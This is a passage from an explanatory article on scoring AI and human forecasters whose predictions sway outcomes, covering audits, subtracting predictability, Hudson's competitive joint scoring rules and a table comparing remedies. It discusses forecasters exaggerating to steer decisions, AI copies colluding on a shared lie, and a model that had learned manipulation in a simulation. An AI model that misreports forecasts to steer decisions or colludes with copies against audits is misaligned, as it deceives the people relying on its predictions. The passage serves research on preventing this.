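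The estimate needs at least two comparable outcomes, because a single bank's survival doesn't show how predictable it was. The estimate is also noisy. With 20 banks, its typical error when the newspaper prints 85% is about 0.02, twice the penalty. Collecting enough cases is much easier for questions that resolve quickly and recur under similar conditions, such as how congested a road is at the same hour each weekday.

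A flat salary removes the reward for predictability too, but it also removes the reward for accuracy, so something else has to discourage lying. Chan suggests audits, which might involve obtaining a forecaster's internal documents to check whether it misreported. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the squared distance between the printed forecast and the honest one, and a failed audit costs c. If the newspaper keeps the quadratic score and adds audits, Chan's formula for the best report becomes

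$$p=p^*+\frac{\alpha\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right)}{1-2\alpha+c}.$$

In the 70% example, c must be 5.6 to bring the report down from 85% to 71%, although the largest possible penalty from the quadratic score alone is 1. A forecaster who reports 71% would fail only one audit in 10,000. A forecaster on a flat salary gains nothing by exaggerating, so an honest report is best for any positive c.

The audit is hard to carry out because an auditor has to know something about the honest forecast to tell how far the printed one is from it. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and also considers it unclear how anyone would penalize an AI system for failing an audit.

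### Setting forecasters against each other

If two forecasters predict the same event, anything that makes the event easier to predict helps both. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* uses this by giving each forecaster its own accuracy score minus the average of its rivals' scores. The resulting scores always add up to zero, and the gain from a more predictable event cancels out.

The cancellation is exact in the straight-line bank example. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts, which are x and y away from the fixed point. Both forecasters face the same true chance of failure, so the q(1 − q) terms cancel, and a little algebra gives the first forecaster's loss minus the second's as

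$$(1-\alpha)(x^2-y^2).$$

When α is below 1, each forecaster does best by reporting the fixed point, whatever the other does. Under ordinary quadratic scores, two such forecasters would have pushed the printed figure to 75.5%.

Hudson's own result concerns conditional forecasts. Suppose the bank manager asks two advisors about both plans, takes the more optimistic forecast for each and chooses the plan with the higher figure. If both advisors honestly say 5% for the merger and 10% for the letter, she sends the letter and they tie. Neither can do better by saying 60% for the merger, because she would then merge and his honest rival would win by 0.55², or about 0.30. If both instead exaggerate the letter's chance to 65%, either can switch to 10% and win by the same amount, because she still follows the other's exaggeration.

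Hudson proves that this works in general when the advisors all know the true probabilities. Whenever no advisor can gain by changing his answer alone, the decision-maker chooses her preferred option and the forecasts about it are honest. She doesn't have to choose at random or tell anyone how much she values each outcome. The advisors have no reason to lie about the other options, but only a weak reason to be accurate about them. She can search a long list by repeatedly asking which half contains the best option, so 1,000 options take only ten comparisons. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and advisors alike, only zero-sum ones can ensure that she chooses her preferred option and gets honest forecasts about it, so training is unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

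The incentive to steer the decision can return when one advisor knows more than the other. Suppose both know that the merger has a 60% chance, but one wrongly thinks that the letter has a 55% chance instead of 10%. The manager now averages their forecasts, a method that Hudson's proof allows for two equally informed advisors. If both report what they believe, she merges and they tie. If the better-informed advisor says that the merger has no chance, the merger's average falls to 30%, below the letter's 32.5%. She sends the letter, and the better-informed advisor wins by 0.45², or about 0.20, because his rival was wrong about the letter. If she had used the more optimistic forecast for each plan, she would have merged despite the lie, but she would then be relying on the most overconfident advisor. Under that method, if the mistaken advisor had put the letter at 70%, she would have sent it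 even if nobody had lied.

Another risk is that advisors collude. They can't all raise their scores this way, because the scores add up to zero. But if they all tell the same lie, nobody's score drops, so a small bribe could be enough to make them lie if they trust each other. Copies of one AI model come closest to having equal knowledge, but if they expect to give identical answers, they may also expect that a shared lie won't lower their scores. Hudson's training method avoids this by treating the other copy's answer as fixed at each update, so each copy still improves its score by moving towards the truth.

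Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately accounted for each prediction's effect on the decision. Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second test, competition between two slightly different predictions from one model reduced manipulation the model had already learned, and worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. The results are encouraging, but the environment was artificial, and using slightly different versions of one model is only a mild test of how the method works when models have unequal knowledge.

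### The remedies compared

The table includes hidden answers for comparison.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | A random draw after each answer, and no other route for the answer to leak | The gain from influencing readers | Some answers go unread, and scores are scarce |
| Conditional forecasts | A complete list of the actions through which the forecast works | Self-defeating forecasts with no accurate answer | More forecasts, and a new incentive to influence the choice |
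| Random choice with weighted scores | A real chance of taking every option | The gain from influencing the choice | Some bad decisions, and rare scores with very high stakes |
| Shares in the result | A value for every outcome | The preference for predictable failure | Little information beyond the plan's expected value |
| Exponential scoring rules | Two outcomes and a limit on α | Most of the misreporting | Very uneven stakes, and a preference for one outcome |
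| Subtracting predictability | Several comparable outcomes for each forecast | The gain from making events predictable | Noisy scores |
| Flat pay with audits | An auditor who can recognize an honest forecast | The gain from exaggerating | The audits, and weaker rewards for skill |
| Competitive scoring | Rivals with equal knowledge who don't collude | The shared gain from predictability | A second forecaster, and weak incentives about untried options |
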